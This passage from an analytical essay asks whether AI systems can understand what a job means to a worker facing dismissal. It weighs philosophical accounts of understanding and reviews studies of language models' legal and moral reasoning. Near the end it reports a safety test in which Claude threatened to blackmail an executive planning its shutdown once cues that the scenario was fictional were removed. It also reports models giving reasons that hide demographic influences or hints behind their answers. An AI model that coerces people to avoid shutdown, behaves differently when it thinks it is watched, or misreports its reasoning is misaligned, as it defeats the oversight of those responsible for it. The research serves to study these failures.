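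Somebody also has to decide what counts as a right answer. MYCIN's evaluators relied on the approval of experts, who sometimes disagreed. An employer who used the same method would be measuring agreement with past managers, and a system could score well by repeating their mistakes. Tribunal rulings are more independent, but they cover only the dismissals that someone contested, and a lawful dismissal can still be foolish or cruel. Measuring the team's output afterwards would cover what the employer cares about but omit what happened to the dismissed worker, which she would want the test to include. Moor expected economic incentives to discourage people from asking such questions, and the firm that saves money with a system is often the one that evaluates it.

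Moor opposed blanket rules, including the rule that humans must always be able to override a computer. He argued that if computers drove cars far more safely than people and human overrides caused crashes, it would be better to prevent the overrides. Such an exception is hard to justify for dismissals, because a human review usually costs the firm only a few days' wages.

Moor reserved for people only the choice of basic goals and values, and of the priorities among them. He thought this a small restriction because people rarely change their basic values, but it is larger than he supposed when the decision is a dismissal. Weighing nine good years against two stoppages on the packing line is a question of priorities, and firms seldom rank their priorities finely enough in advance to settle a case. Moor could answer that people should fix the ranking and let the machine apply it. But when the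 ranking doesn't settle a case, the machine has to set a priority itself, which he forbids, or pass the case to a person. Andon Labs told Luna to make a profit, and the published accounts don't show anyone telling it how much an employee's job should count against that.

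## What would a machine need in order to understand what a job means to someone?

Deciding how much an employee's job should count against profit requires some idea of what the job is worth to the employee. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have such an idea, and most of their answers fall under five accounts. One invented case shows where the accounts differ.

A woman works in the dispatch office of a furniture company, where her shift starts at eight. Since January she has come in late eleven times, usually by about twenty minutes. Her mother had a stroke in the winter and can no longer stay home alone, and the care assistant who takes over in the mornings often arrives late. The woman has told nobody at work because she thinks her manager would stop relying on her, and she dreads her colleagues' pity. Her wages pay for the assistant, and the office is the one place where nobody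 asks how her mother is.

The attendance system has only the worker's clock-in times. Even a wise human manager with the same file wouldn't know about the mother, so not knowing isn't in itself a failure of understanding. Understanding depends on whether a decision-maker would suspect that something was missing, and how much it would grasp once the worker explained.

### Giving and using reasons

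Moral understanding means grasping why an act is right or wrong, well enough to explain it and apply the reasons to new cases. The Oxford philosopher Alison Hills defines it by what a person who has it can do. Suppose that dismissing the dispatch worker would be wrong (p), because she is late on her mother's account and an 8:30 start would solve the problem (q). On the definition Hills gives in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), someone who understands why p believes that p, believes that q is the reason, and in suitable circumstances can do six things:

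1. Follow someone else's explanation of why p.
2. Explain why p in their own words.
3. Conclude that p on learning that q.
4. Draw a similar conclusion, p′, from a similar reason, q′. For example, a man who leaves early to take his son to dialysis should also keep his job.
5. Give the right reason, q, on learning that p.
6. Give the right reason, q′, on learning that p′.

A person can know that p and still be unable to do most of this. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) discusses why it seems odd to take someone's word on a moral question. One explanation is that people ought to use their own moral understanding instead. A manager who keeps the dispatch worker only because the personnel department told him to has done the right thing, but he may not know what to do about the man with the son. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* reports that Hills also thinks acting on someone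 else's moral say-so is incompatible with morally worthy action. Altepeter, in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, quotes Hills's description of the virtuous person as "her own moral compass". A manager who adopts a software system's recommendation without grasping the reasons for it is taking moral testimony from a machine.

The list does not include a body, feelings or a life. If a language model can have beliefs and do all six things, it understands why the dismissal would be wrong. Experiments are needed to find out whether current models can do them.

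A sceptic will suspect that a model could pass by repeating advice columns about employees with sick parents. Hills would answer by pointing to the new cases. A tester can change one fact at a time, such as by adding that the worker has already turned down three offers of a later start, or that the mother has a full-time nurse. Each change should alter the verdict or the reasons, but a recited answer would probably stay the same.

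Each ability on the list, though, starts from an explanation, a reason or a verdict that somebody has already supplied. The list leaves out the ability to look at eleven late mornings from a previously punctual employee and wonder what has happened at home. Luna had the same trouble with its handbook. Hills could fairly reply that she was defining understanding, not curiosity. An employer needs both in a decision-maker and would have to test for them separately.

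### Connecting words to the world

Someone might produce all the right sentences about the dispatch worker without knowing that the sentences are about her. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese symbols and a book of English instructions for handling them. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions, and he matches the shapes against the book and passes shapes back. In a later summary, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle says the symbols stand for a computer's database and the book for its program.

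Suppose someone describes the dispatch worker on the slip of paper and asks what her employer should do. The man sends back a slip recommending an 8:30 start. This is good advice, but he has no idea that it concerns a mother, a job or even a person. He has everything the program has, so, by Searle's argument, running a program can't be enough for understanding.

Many critics replied that the man is only one part, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book, do the matching in his head and still not know what any of it meant. Others suggested putting the program in a robot with a camera. Searle thought the camera would only send him more symbols.

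Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, took the robot more seriously. He compared a purely symbolic system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more definitions. He proposed grounding some words in the ability to recognise things through the senses, then building other words from them. A child who can pick out horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". "Mother" and "late" could get their meaning fairly directly, while "livelihood" would take a long chain of descriptions.

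On this view, a model trained only on text understands nothing about the dispatch worker. Harnad (2025) takes this view of ChatGPT in *Language writ large*, although he admits to being surprised by how much it can do.

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that worries of this kind rest on an outdated picture of how words refer. They have never been to the Tianzi mountains in China, but they can talk about them because their use of the name goes back through other speakers to the place. They argue that a language model's words connect to the world in much the same way, through the human writing in its training data. If the dispatch worker types that her mother has had a stroke, the model's reply is about strokes. Searle would call this borrowed meaning. Cappelen and Dever answer that people borrow meaning too. Someone who thinks that quarks come in three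 colours got the content of that thought from physicists.

They are probably right about reference, but a defender of grounding can accept this and still object that referring to something requires very little knowledge of it. A person can refer to dialysis with hardly any idea of what it involves. So the issue is how much a system can learn about a livelihood from words alone. It can probably learn a good deal, because so much of what a job means to people consists of bills, promises, routines and standing, which they talk about constantly. Nobody could learn the smell of a dispatch office from words, but a manager can decide this case without knowing it.

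Being cut off from the worker matters more. Cappelen and Dever point out that someone who doubts one piece of testimony can ask for another. The attendance system can't, so it will treat 8:20 as all there is to know until somebody gives it a way to ask her and gives her a way to reply.

### Having something to lose

The philosopher John Haugeland thought that computers "don't give a damn", and he considered this a more basic problem than their lack of cameras. As Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* explains his reasoning, a computer has no sense of self, so guilt, shame or embarrassment can't make it feel smaller. Some of what people say makes sense only to a listener who has felt vulnerable in that way. A translator who puts an embarrassing episode into German, for instance, has to see what was embarrassing about it.

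The dispatch worker's silence makes sense only given this. One sentence to her manager might save her job, but she would rather keep getting warnings than say it. An observer who knew nothing of shame would think she was irrational or didn't care whether she kept the job.

*Haugeland's understanding* (2025) applies the idea to language models. It argues that a system can understand only if it cares about things and can take responsibility. If so, nobody could build a system that understands and add the caring afterwards.

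Brian Cantwell Smith, who worked on the foundations of computing for decades, drew a related distinction between reckoning and judgment. *Reckoning and Judgment* uses "reckoning" for the calculative rationality that computers excel at. By judgment, Smith means deliberation by someone committed to getting the world right and acting responsibly in it. A review of his 2019 book, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, describes its central thesis as the claim that present systems are excellent at reckoning but still far from judgment. *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) made the same case to a general audience. A system that only reckons processes the clock-in time without considering what it might mean, while someone with judgment takes it as a sign of something and would be troubled to find out that they had misread it.

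Cappelen and Dever reply that language models do have things at stake. ChatGPT wants to answer questions, they argue, and people could thwart that want by deleting it or training it on misinformation. Things can therefore go better or worse for it, though they allow that the difference may always be small. Even if they are right, a frustrated wish to answer questions is only faintly like losing a livelihood. And if an agent like Luna really had its shop's profit at stake, it would have a motive to dismiss people.

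Having a personal stake can also impair a person's judgment. Courts disqualify a judge who stands to gain from the result, and a manager who fears for his own job may be especially unwilling to risk making an exception for someone else. Haugeland's defenders can answer that he asked for a life that can go badly, not a stake in the case. The disqualified judge and her replacement both have such a life.

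One possible reason a computer would lack such a life is that it has no living body. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that living things have "skin in the game" because a cell has to keep rebuilding its own material and boundary, and dies when it stops. A computer doesn't rebuild itself, just as a car factory makes cars but not itself. On Seth's theory, emotions are the brain's best guesses about the state of the body, and they help keep the body alive.

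Seth's argument is about consciousness, and he makes clear that it supports less than people sometimes conclude from it. Intelligence is about what a system can do, so a good enough simulation of it may count as the real thing. A computer that simulates chess is playing a version of chess, but nothing gets wet when it simulates a storm. The dispute over the dispatch worker is about whether understanding her is more like chess, as Hills's definition implies, or more like rain, as Haugeland's does. Seth's biological argument can't settle which definition is right.

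Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems, and *Steam-engine naturalism* objects to Seth's claim that only biological systems can be conscious. Seth accepts that some future machine might be alive in the relevant sense without being made of carbon. His argument gives us reason to doubt that today's language models feel anything, but it doesn't show that they understand nothing.

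### Having felt it

People who have nursed a parent through an illness often say that nobody else can understand it. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul makes a more precise argument, that some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way and may also change what they care about. Her best-known example is having a child. Caring for a parent after a stroke could well be another, and so could losing a job.

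If understanding what the job means to the dispatch worker requires having felt something like her situation, a language model without experiences cannot understand it. Even if a model had experiences, they would be unlikely to include having a sick mother or an empty bank account. Weizenbaum made a similar argument about hands and hope.

In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list of six abilities can't explain why first-personal experience matters so much to acquiring it. Someone who has been through a dismissal often sees at once what is wrong with a particular one. Hills could reply that experience is a good way to gain the six abilities but isn't part of them, so a person who gained them some other way would understand just as well.

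Jodi Halpern, Carlos Montemayor and Abrol Fairweather argue in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (2022) that a machine can't supply the emotional empathy that patients need. Halpern has long held that a doctor's own emotional response helps the doctor notice what matters to a patient. Such a response would also be useful in the dispatch office. A manager who feels worried on seeing an exhausted employee may ask if everything is all right, and so find out about the mother without any record of her. But a firm could get part of the same benefit from a simple rule, such as having someone talk to any employee whose punctuality suddenly changes, though the rule wouldn't tell that person how to ask.

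A human judge is a good test of the experience account. Suppose the company dismisses the dispatch worker and she takes her case to an employment tribunal. The judge went from school to university to a law firm to the bench, has never been out of work, and has two healthy parents. If nobody can understand a loss they have not felt, the judge doesn't understand the worker's loss, yet hardly anyone would say that the judge must step down.

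Someone who believes in the experience account could accept that the judge should step down. That would disqualify a large share of the people who now decide such cases, and it would favour judges who might assume that every dismissal was like their own. A believer could instead say that the judge lacks understanding but can decide well without it, by listening to the evidence. In that case, a machine's lack of experience is not by itself a reason to stop it from deciding.

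The most promising reply is that the judge has felt enough other things to imagine the worker's position. She has been ashamed, tired and frightened about someone she loves, while a machine that has never felt anything has no feelings to draw on. This keeps the difference between the judge and the machine, but it weakens the account, which no longer requires her to have had the worker's experience. Researchers could also test this reply. If this kind of imagination improves decisions about dismissal, people who use it should notice things that a well-informed system without feelings misses. If they don't, the worker may still value the company of someone who has felt such things, but those feelings add little to the decision.

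Paul's argument also applies to the dispatch worker, who has never lost a job either. If dismissal is transformative, she doesn't yet know what it would be like, and neither does anyone else who might speak for her. The best guide for everyone would then be the testimony of people who have been dismissed, and a language model has read far more of that than any judge has.

### Treating it as a mind and seeing if that works

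Daniel Dennett starts from how people make sense of one another, whereas all the accounts so far look for something behind the system's behaviour or test specific skills. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On his view, a thing really has beliefs and desires if this method works reliably across a wide range of situations and nothing simpler works as well, because having them means being predictable in this way.

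Cappelen and Dever reach a similar place without relying on a theory of mind. Their argument has three steps:

1. Anyone can observe that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. Asked to plan a weekend in Paris, it understands the request and makes suggestions.
2. Such abilities come together with others. Whatever understands English questions knows what English words mean, and whatever reliably answers questions on a topic knows and believes things about it. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals and reasoning.
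3. So ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent.

They deliberately leave consciousness out. When the dispatch worker tells a model about her mother, it might ask whether the assistant could come earlier, then suggest an 8:30 start and help her word the request without mentioning the stroke. They would say a model that did this had plainly understood her.

ELIZA's users also felt understood, but Dennett answers this objection well. Treating ELIZA as a mind works for a few exchanges and then fails, and its list of keywords predicts its replies much better. Cappelen and Dever instead weigh billions of conversations with ChatGPT against a few theorists' reactions to an odd story about a locked room. Their argument is weaker, because if the users are all making the same mistake for the same reason, a billion conversations are hardly better evidence than a hundred.

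They also don't think that a model's mistakes prove much. Small children give irrelevant answers and refuse to speak because an imaginary friend told them not to, and nobody concludes that they have no minds. This is a fair reply to someone who denies that models have minds, but it is less help to an employer who needs to know whether the system will understand this worker on the day it matters. Luna said sensible things about livelihoods but didn't ask about the lateness. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues credit systems with understanding in particular areas, so that image recognisers understand something of objects and scenes, and language models understand something of language. That fits the employer's need better, since a system may understand a request for a holiday plan and still miss what a late arrival means.

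Researchers also study how models work internally. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes several tiers of understanding. At the highest tier, a compact mechanism that connects facts replaces a store of memorised ones. The paper finds internal organisation that could support something like understanding, but also that models run quite different mechanisms side by side, in a way that people seem not to. If that holds for moral questions, a model might use something like a principle for the dispatch worker and recall for the man with the son, and write equally fluent prose about both.

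Cappelen and Dever doubt that such findings reveal thoughts without further philosophical argument. If neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever someone thought about Aristotle, they say, that wouldn't show that the person was thinking about Argentina. Their caution is reasonable, but an employer can use the findings to judge where a system might fail without settling that question. A mechanism that depends on recall is more likely to fail on an unusual worker.

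### Understanding someone without caring about her

Suppose the dispatch worker finally tells her manager everything. He wants her gone without having to pay her off, so he moves her start to seven o'clock. He knows the assistant can't come so early, that she will now be late every day, that she is too proud to ask for another favour, and that she will resign by the summer. He also knows what the office means to her and that her wages pay for her mother's care. His plan works only because he understands exactly what he is taking away, though he doesn't care about it.

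Haugeland refused to separate thought from feeling in understanding language, and the callous manager is only a partial counterexample to his view. The manager doesn't care about the worker, but he cares about plenty of other things, including himself, and he knows how to use her shame because he has felt shame himself. His case shows that people can understand a loss without caring about the person who suffers it, but it leaves open whether something that cared about nothing could understand that loss.

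The opposite, caring about someone but misunderstanding them badly, is also common. A kind colleague who found out about the mother might organise a collection, and so publicly show the woman the pity she had been trying to avoid.

So a machine that understands workers won't necessarily treat them well. A system that modelled the dispatch worker perfectly could use the model to find her a better start time, or to pick out the employees who will leave without objecting. Better understanding would make it better at either task, and which one it did would depend on the goal its owners gave it and the limits they set. A human manager's sympathy may sometimes interfere with a bad instruction, though the callous manager shows that employers shouldn't rely on this too heavily. Nobody should count on software to have a similar safeguard.

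An employer can still require the conduct that caring usually produces, such as asking before judging, listening to the answer, and looking for a milder response. The table shows, for each account, what would count as evidence of understanding and whether a system that fails to meet that standard should lose the right to decide. It doesn't cover the separate argument that a worker is owed a human decision however well the machine performs.

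| Account | What would count as evidence | Is failing it a reason to bar the system from deciding? |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | It explains its verdict, and changes it correctly when a tester changes the facts | Yes. It will misjudge workers whose cases are unusual |
| Grounding | It can recognise the things its basic words stand for; for Cappelen and Dever, its words descend from human use | Not in itself. Being unable to question the worker or check the record is a reason |
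| Something at stake | It has a life that can go badly, and takes responsibility for its mistakes | Only from deciding alone. Somebody who can take responsibility has to answer for the result |
| Felt experience | It has relevant feelings, for which nobody has an agreed test | No, or the judge who has never lost a job would have to go too |
| Interpretation | Treating it as having beliefs and goals predicts what it does, over long and varied dealings | Yes, wherever the predictions break down, because nobody can then rely on it |

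## How do current language models reason about such cases?

Of these accounts, ability is the easiest to test. Most of the experiments use court cases, moral dilemmas and job applications rather than dismissals, so applying their results to the dispatch worker takes some inference. To advise her employer well, a model would have to name the considerations that matter, such as her mother's stroke, and weigh them the same way when something irrelevant changes, such as her name or the wording of the question. The reasons it gives would also have to be the ones that produced its answer.

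Most of the models in these experiments came out between 2023 and 2025, and their makers have since replaced them, so the results are a better guide to the kinds of mistakes models can make than to how often current models make them.

### Naming what matters

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Comparing them shows how much each factor affects the result when the other stays fixed.

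Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy did not. Law students had responded the same way, but judges responded more to sympathy than to precedent. The result for judges is less precise because there were only about eight judges for each version. Tech.co's *Study*, a trade-press account, says that GPT-4o followed the law in over 90% of cases and the students did so in 85%.

*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, reports that GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The model still did so when the researchers told it to consider sympathy or asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule.

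Whether this was a mistake is debatable. A judge who goes easier on a likeable war criminal may be treating two equally guilty people differently. Posner and Saran are more inclined to defend such a judge, because experienced judges may know when following precedent would be unjust. The experiment can't settle this, since nobody established which rulings were right. The dispatch worker's case is easier, because her mother's stroke explains why she is late and suggests what to do about it. A model that dismissed the stroke as a plea for sympathy would misunderstand the case.

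A model that lists the right considerations may also still reason badly. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that when models attempted the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, the most advanced ones, notably GPT-4.1, wrote rulings that resembled real ones in format and tone. The judges who read them found "cardinal errors" of legal logic and procedure, and one warned that such a text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". A shop manager reading a dismissal memo would be much less likely than a judge to notice such errors.

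### Balancing a rule against a person's circumstances

D'Amato suggested in the 1970s that courts could start by letting computers decide which state's law applies to a case. Posner and his collaborators have since given almost exactly that task to newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, asking them which state's law should govern a claim over a car accident. Other researchers had earlier put the same question to judges. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, which reports a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes.

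"Mistake" here means any departure from the law, including one that a flexible legal standard might permit. The models did equally well under a strict rule and a flexible standard. That is impressive if the standard had one right answer, but if it was supposed to leave room for discretion, the result is worrying. Posner noted that law students also apply rules rigidly and asked his audience whether they would want law students to be judges.

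In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) studied this rigidity on a larger scale. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the particular case. The models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning when told to follow the law, and they disregarded the rule when told to decide by what was just.

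So the models can respond to considerations of justice, but the instruction determines whether they do. If the furniture company tells the model to "apply the attendance policy to this employee", the dispatch worker probably loses her job. If the company tells it to "decide what would be fair", she probably keeps it, and so might a colleague who has simply been oversleeping. Whoever wrote the prompt has largely decided the outcome, possibly without considering her case or anyone else's.

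The models' rigidity may be a habit of obedience that developers could train away, since a system told to follow the law is only doing as it was told when it follows it. Katz and Zamir found that models became somewhat less rigid when a prompt asked them to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict what judges would do. This casts doubt on the claim, in the Claude-drafted summary of the earlier experiment, that formalism is "deeply embedded" in the architecture. But the models remained far more rigid than people, and asking them to give reasons hardly changed their answers. An employer therefore can't assume that requiring a written justification will make a model consider the worker more carefully.

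The models also varied much less than people did when deciding the same case. This is an advantage for workers with identical records, whom managers with different tempers might treat differently. But if a model misjudges what a late arrival means, it will probably do so in every warehouse that uses it, while one manager's mistake affects only the people who work for him.

### When the wording changes and the case does not

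A model's answers can change too little with a person's circumstances and still change with the wording of the question. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that pitted self-interest against the common good. Other dilemmas pitted the best overall outcome against a moral rule. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, used GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3.

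In the dilemmas about moral rules, the models usually preferred doing nothing to doing something, and this omission bias was stronger than people's. Cheung and colleagues found the same bias in a second study with 490 participants. Unlike people, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no" in that study, even when the question was rephrased so that "no" recommended the opposite action.

Suppose that a model without this bias would favour keeping the dispatch worker 60% of the time, and that the bias adds 15 percentage points to whichever answer is "no". If the model is asked "Should we dismiss her?", it answers "no" 75% of the time, and she usually keeps her job. If it is asked "Should we keep her on?" about the same facts, it answers "no" 55% of the time, and she loses her job more often than not.

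Omission bias could make a model more likely to protect someone whose job continues unless her manager acts, but less likely to protect someone whose benefit stops unless an official renews it. Neither study tested decisions of this kind.

People have omission bias too, as PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* points out, so the bias alone doesn't show that the models aren't reasoning. The preference for answering "no" is harder to defend, because the wording of a question is no reason to dismiss or keep anyone. GPT-4o didn't show this preference, which suggests that it isn't inevitable in language models.

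Details about the people involved can also change models' answers. Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models in 50,400 trials of four ethical dilemmas, varying protected attributes, such as race or sex, of the people in them. All nine models showed significant biases, but the groups they favoured depended on the model and the dilemma, so an employer who checked one model for bias would learn little about another.

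### Do the stated reasons produce the answer?

A model's explanation could help an employer catch such problems if it is faithful. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this on hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave models real résumés from the information technology sector and asked whether to interview the candidate, changing only the name to suggest a different race or gender. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination.

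With a simple prompt, the warnings worked and the models showed little bias. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from the careers page of Meta or General Motors. Interview rates for otherwise identical candidates then differed by up to 12 percentage points. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2% to 11%. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. This held for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash as well as the open models.

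Asking the leading models to reason in writing before they answered removed the racial gap, but the gap came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the models' reasoning, either by searching for keywords or by having GPT-4o read it. They looked especially closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, whose training had included written reasoning. In one scenario it chose Black and female candidates for interviews at rates 10–11% higher, and its decisions on 63 résumés flipped when the name or another demographic signal changed. It justified its decisions on those 63 résumés on neutral-sounding grounds and never mentioned race or gender.

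A single changed decision could be chance, but a consistent gap between identical résumés can't come from the qualifications the models cited. The experiment covers only hiring, so a model choosing whom to lay off might favour different groups or none. The models' failure to disclose the bias is more worrying than its direction, because an employer who read every justification would still have missed it.

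Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured how often reasoning leaves out an influence of this sort. He gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, all of which write out their reasoning before answering. Each model saw every question without help and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint:

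faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

Across 41,832 runs, a hint influenced the answer in 10,276, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of those (69.7%). The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not strongly related to model size. According to Young, an earlier study found that two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, usually left such hints out of their reasoning.

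These figures depend heavily on the counting method. For the main count, Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method accepted any reasoning that contained the right keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4's count | Acknowledged, by the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
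| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion is the hint most like the leading question that a staff member put to Luna, and the two counts differ most for this hint. Models nearly always mentioned the professor, but about half the time their reasoning didn't present the opinion as something the answer depended on. Similarly, a line in Luna's file such as "the staff member seems to favour dismissal" would not by itself have shown how much weight the staff member's view had.

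Reviewers who read only a model's final answer see even less. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment, which may be too strong a conclusion because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, an employer who keeps only the final recommendation discards the more informative text.

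*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this way of measuring. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and points out that a model may also mention a hint that had no influence on it. The objection is right about the word "faithful", since a model can give two faithful reasons while omitting a third. The qualifications that Claude cited for those 63 candidates may well have counted, along with the name. But a worker dismissed partly for lateness and partly for her surname has a complaint even if the lateness was a real reason, so she needs an explanation that is complete as well as faithful.

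Posner raises the same doubt about models as judges, saying it isn't clear that the reasons they give are "the motivations for their actual decisions". He adds that written judicial opinions often give an official story that differs from how judges really decide. Models learn from those opinions, so they may pick up the official story but not how the decisions were actually made.

### Looking inside the model

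Researchers can sometimes check an explanation against what happens inside the model. At each layer of processing, a model represents a piece of text as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Karvonen and Marks averaged the vectors for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and used the scaled difference between the averages to define a direction u that tracks race. They then edited every vector v as the model read a résumé:

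v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v points along the race direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit moves every candidate to that midpoint and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. A similar edit along a second direction did the same for gender. In the open models, which allow access to these vectors, the gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5%, and usually below 1%. The edit also worked when a model had to infer race from membership of a college's alumni network. Scores on a test of general knowledge dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

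Editing the model's representation of race reduces the bias and also helps to explain it. If the edit closes the gap, that representation influenced who got an interview, whatever the written reasons were.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a more general way to read a model's internal concepts. Their technique, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to a vector h at layer ℓ would affect the model's final layer, at that point in the text or later on. They average this effect over positions in the text and a thousand prompts:

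J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

Researchers can multiply a vector by J_ℓ and then apply the model's usual step for turning its final layer into words. This gives a ranked list of words that the vector tends to make the model say. Averaging over many prompts picks out concepts that the model could talk about, even if it doesn't in this case. Gurnee and colleagues call the collection of these patterns the J-space.

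A concept that appears in the J-space might still be a by-product of reasoning that happens elsewhere. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) tests this by replacing one concept with another and checking whether Claude's answers change. When Claude is asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in the J-space, though neither the question nor the answer contains the word. Replacing the "spider" pattern with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changes Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, so several kinds of reasoning use the same representation.

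The researchers also removed all the active contents of the J-space. Claude still wrote fluently, recognised sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it lost almost all its ability to reason in multiple steps. A considerate message to an employee is therefore weak evidence that a model has reasoned about her, since a model can write fluently without the part that seems to do such reasoning.

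In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although they hadn't trained it to act differently then. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in its J-space, and removing them largely undid the improvement. Moral concepts can thus affect what a model does as well as what it says. The result doesn't show that the model grasps why honesty matters, which Hills's definition also requires.

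Other findings make the moral experiments harder to trust. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 can blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down, but it never does. However, "fake" and "fictional" appear in its J-space while it reads the emails, and when the researchers removed those and related patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. So a model that handles an invented dismissal very carefully might be less careful with a real one.

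The lens identifies only concepts that match a single unit of the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one, so it would be poorly suited to detecting a thought such as "the wages pay for her mother's carer". Another limitation is that Anthropic was studying its own models. *J-Space*, a post on Hugging Face, reproduced a small example on an open model, which is useful but far from an independent test of the larger claims.

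This work bears on the ability account because it shows that concepts contribute to a model's reasoning. It neither supports nor weakens the accounts based on stakes and felt experience. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether a model experiences anything, a question Dehaene and Naccache (2026) took up in a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* When Anthropic's researchers removed the J-space while Claude was describing what it is like to be itself, or somebody else's experience in an imagined scene, the description became flat and mechanical. The J-space seems to help a model write about experience, whether its own or someone else's. A model might use the concept of shame to work out why the dispatch worker has kept quiet without ever having felt shame.

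### Do models reason about livelihoods?

Someone who thinks models reason with ethical concepts can build a good case from these results. Models use concepts that nobody has mentioned, apply them to several questions, and change their answers when an experimenter changes the concept, which is a large part of reasoning with a concept. Ethical concepts can affect their conduct in the same way. Models can also consider justice when asked to, so their rigid rulings may come more from obedience than from an inability to recognize what is just. Their biases don't prove that they aren't reasoning, because a judge who is swayed by a likeable defendant is still reasoning, and the newer models made fewer legal errors than judges did. Since the ability works for spiders, countries and honesty, it would be surprising if it failed for questions about someone's job.

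The opposing view is that a model can have an ability without using it in a particular worker's case. Fluent advice can come from parts of the model that do little multi-step reasoning. An applicant's name can change who gets an interview even though the model's explanation cites experience, and the form of a question can change a moral verdict. On this view, the model often reaches a verdict by association and then writes the kind of justification that usually goes with it. Katz and Zamir found no balancing of a rule against a particular person's circumstances, which is the part of a dismissal that most needs judgment. The experimenters had also given the model the relevant facts, which nobody had done in the case of the woman with the sick mother.

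The evidence supports both cases as far as they go. Current models can probably reason about what a job means to someone, but nobody should assume that a given recommendation came from such reasoning. An employer needs the reasoning to happen every time, and these experiments give good grounds for doubting that it does. Andon Labs' replays of Luna's decision don't help much here, because they changed the model and left the employee's file the same. More useful tests would change the file:

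1. Change facts that matter, as Hills's definition requires, and also details that don't. A different surname shouldn't affect the verdict, and nor should asking "Should we keep her on?" instead of "Should we dismiss her?"
2. Supply both the attendance policy and the worker's circumstances without saying which comes first, then make the circumstances gradually more serious. A model that balances the two should give way at some point. One that merely follows the most prominent instruction will stay put however bad things get.
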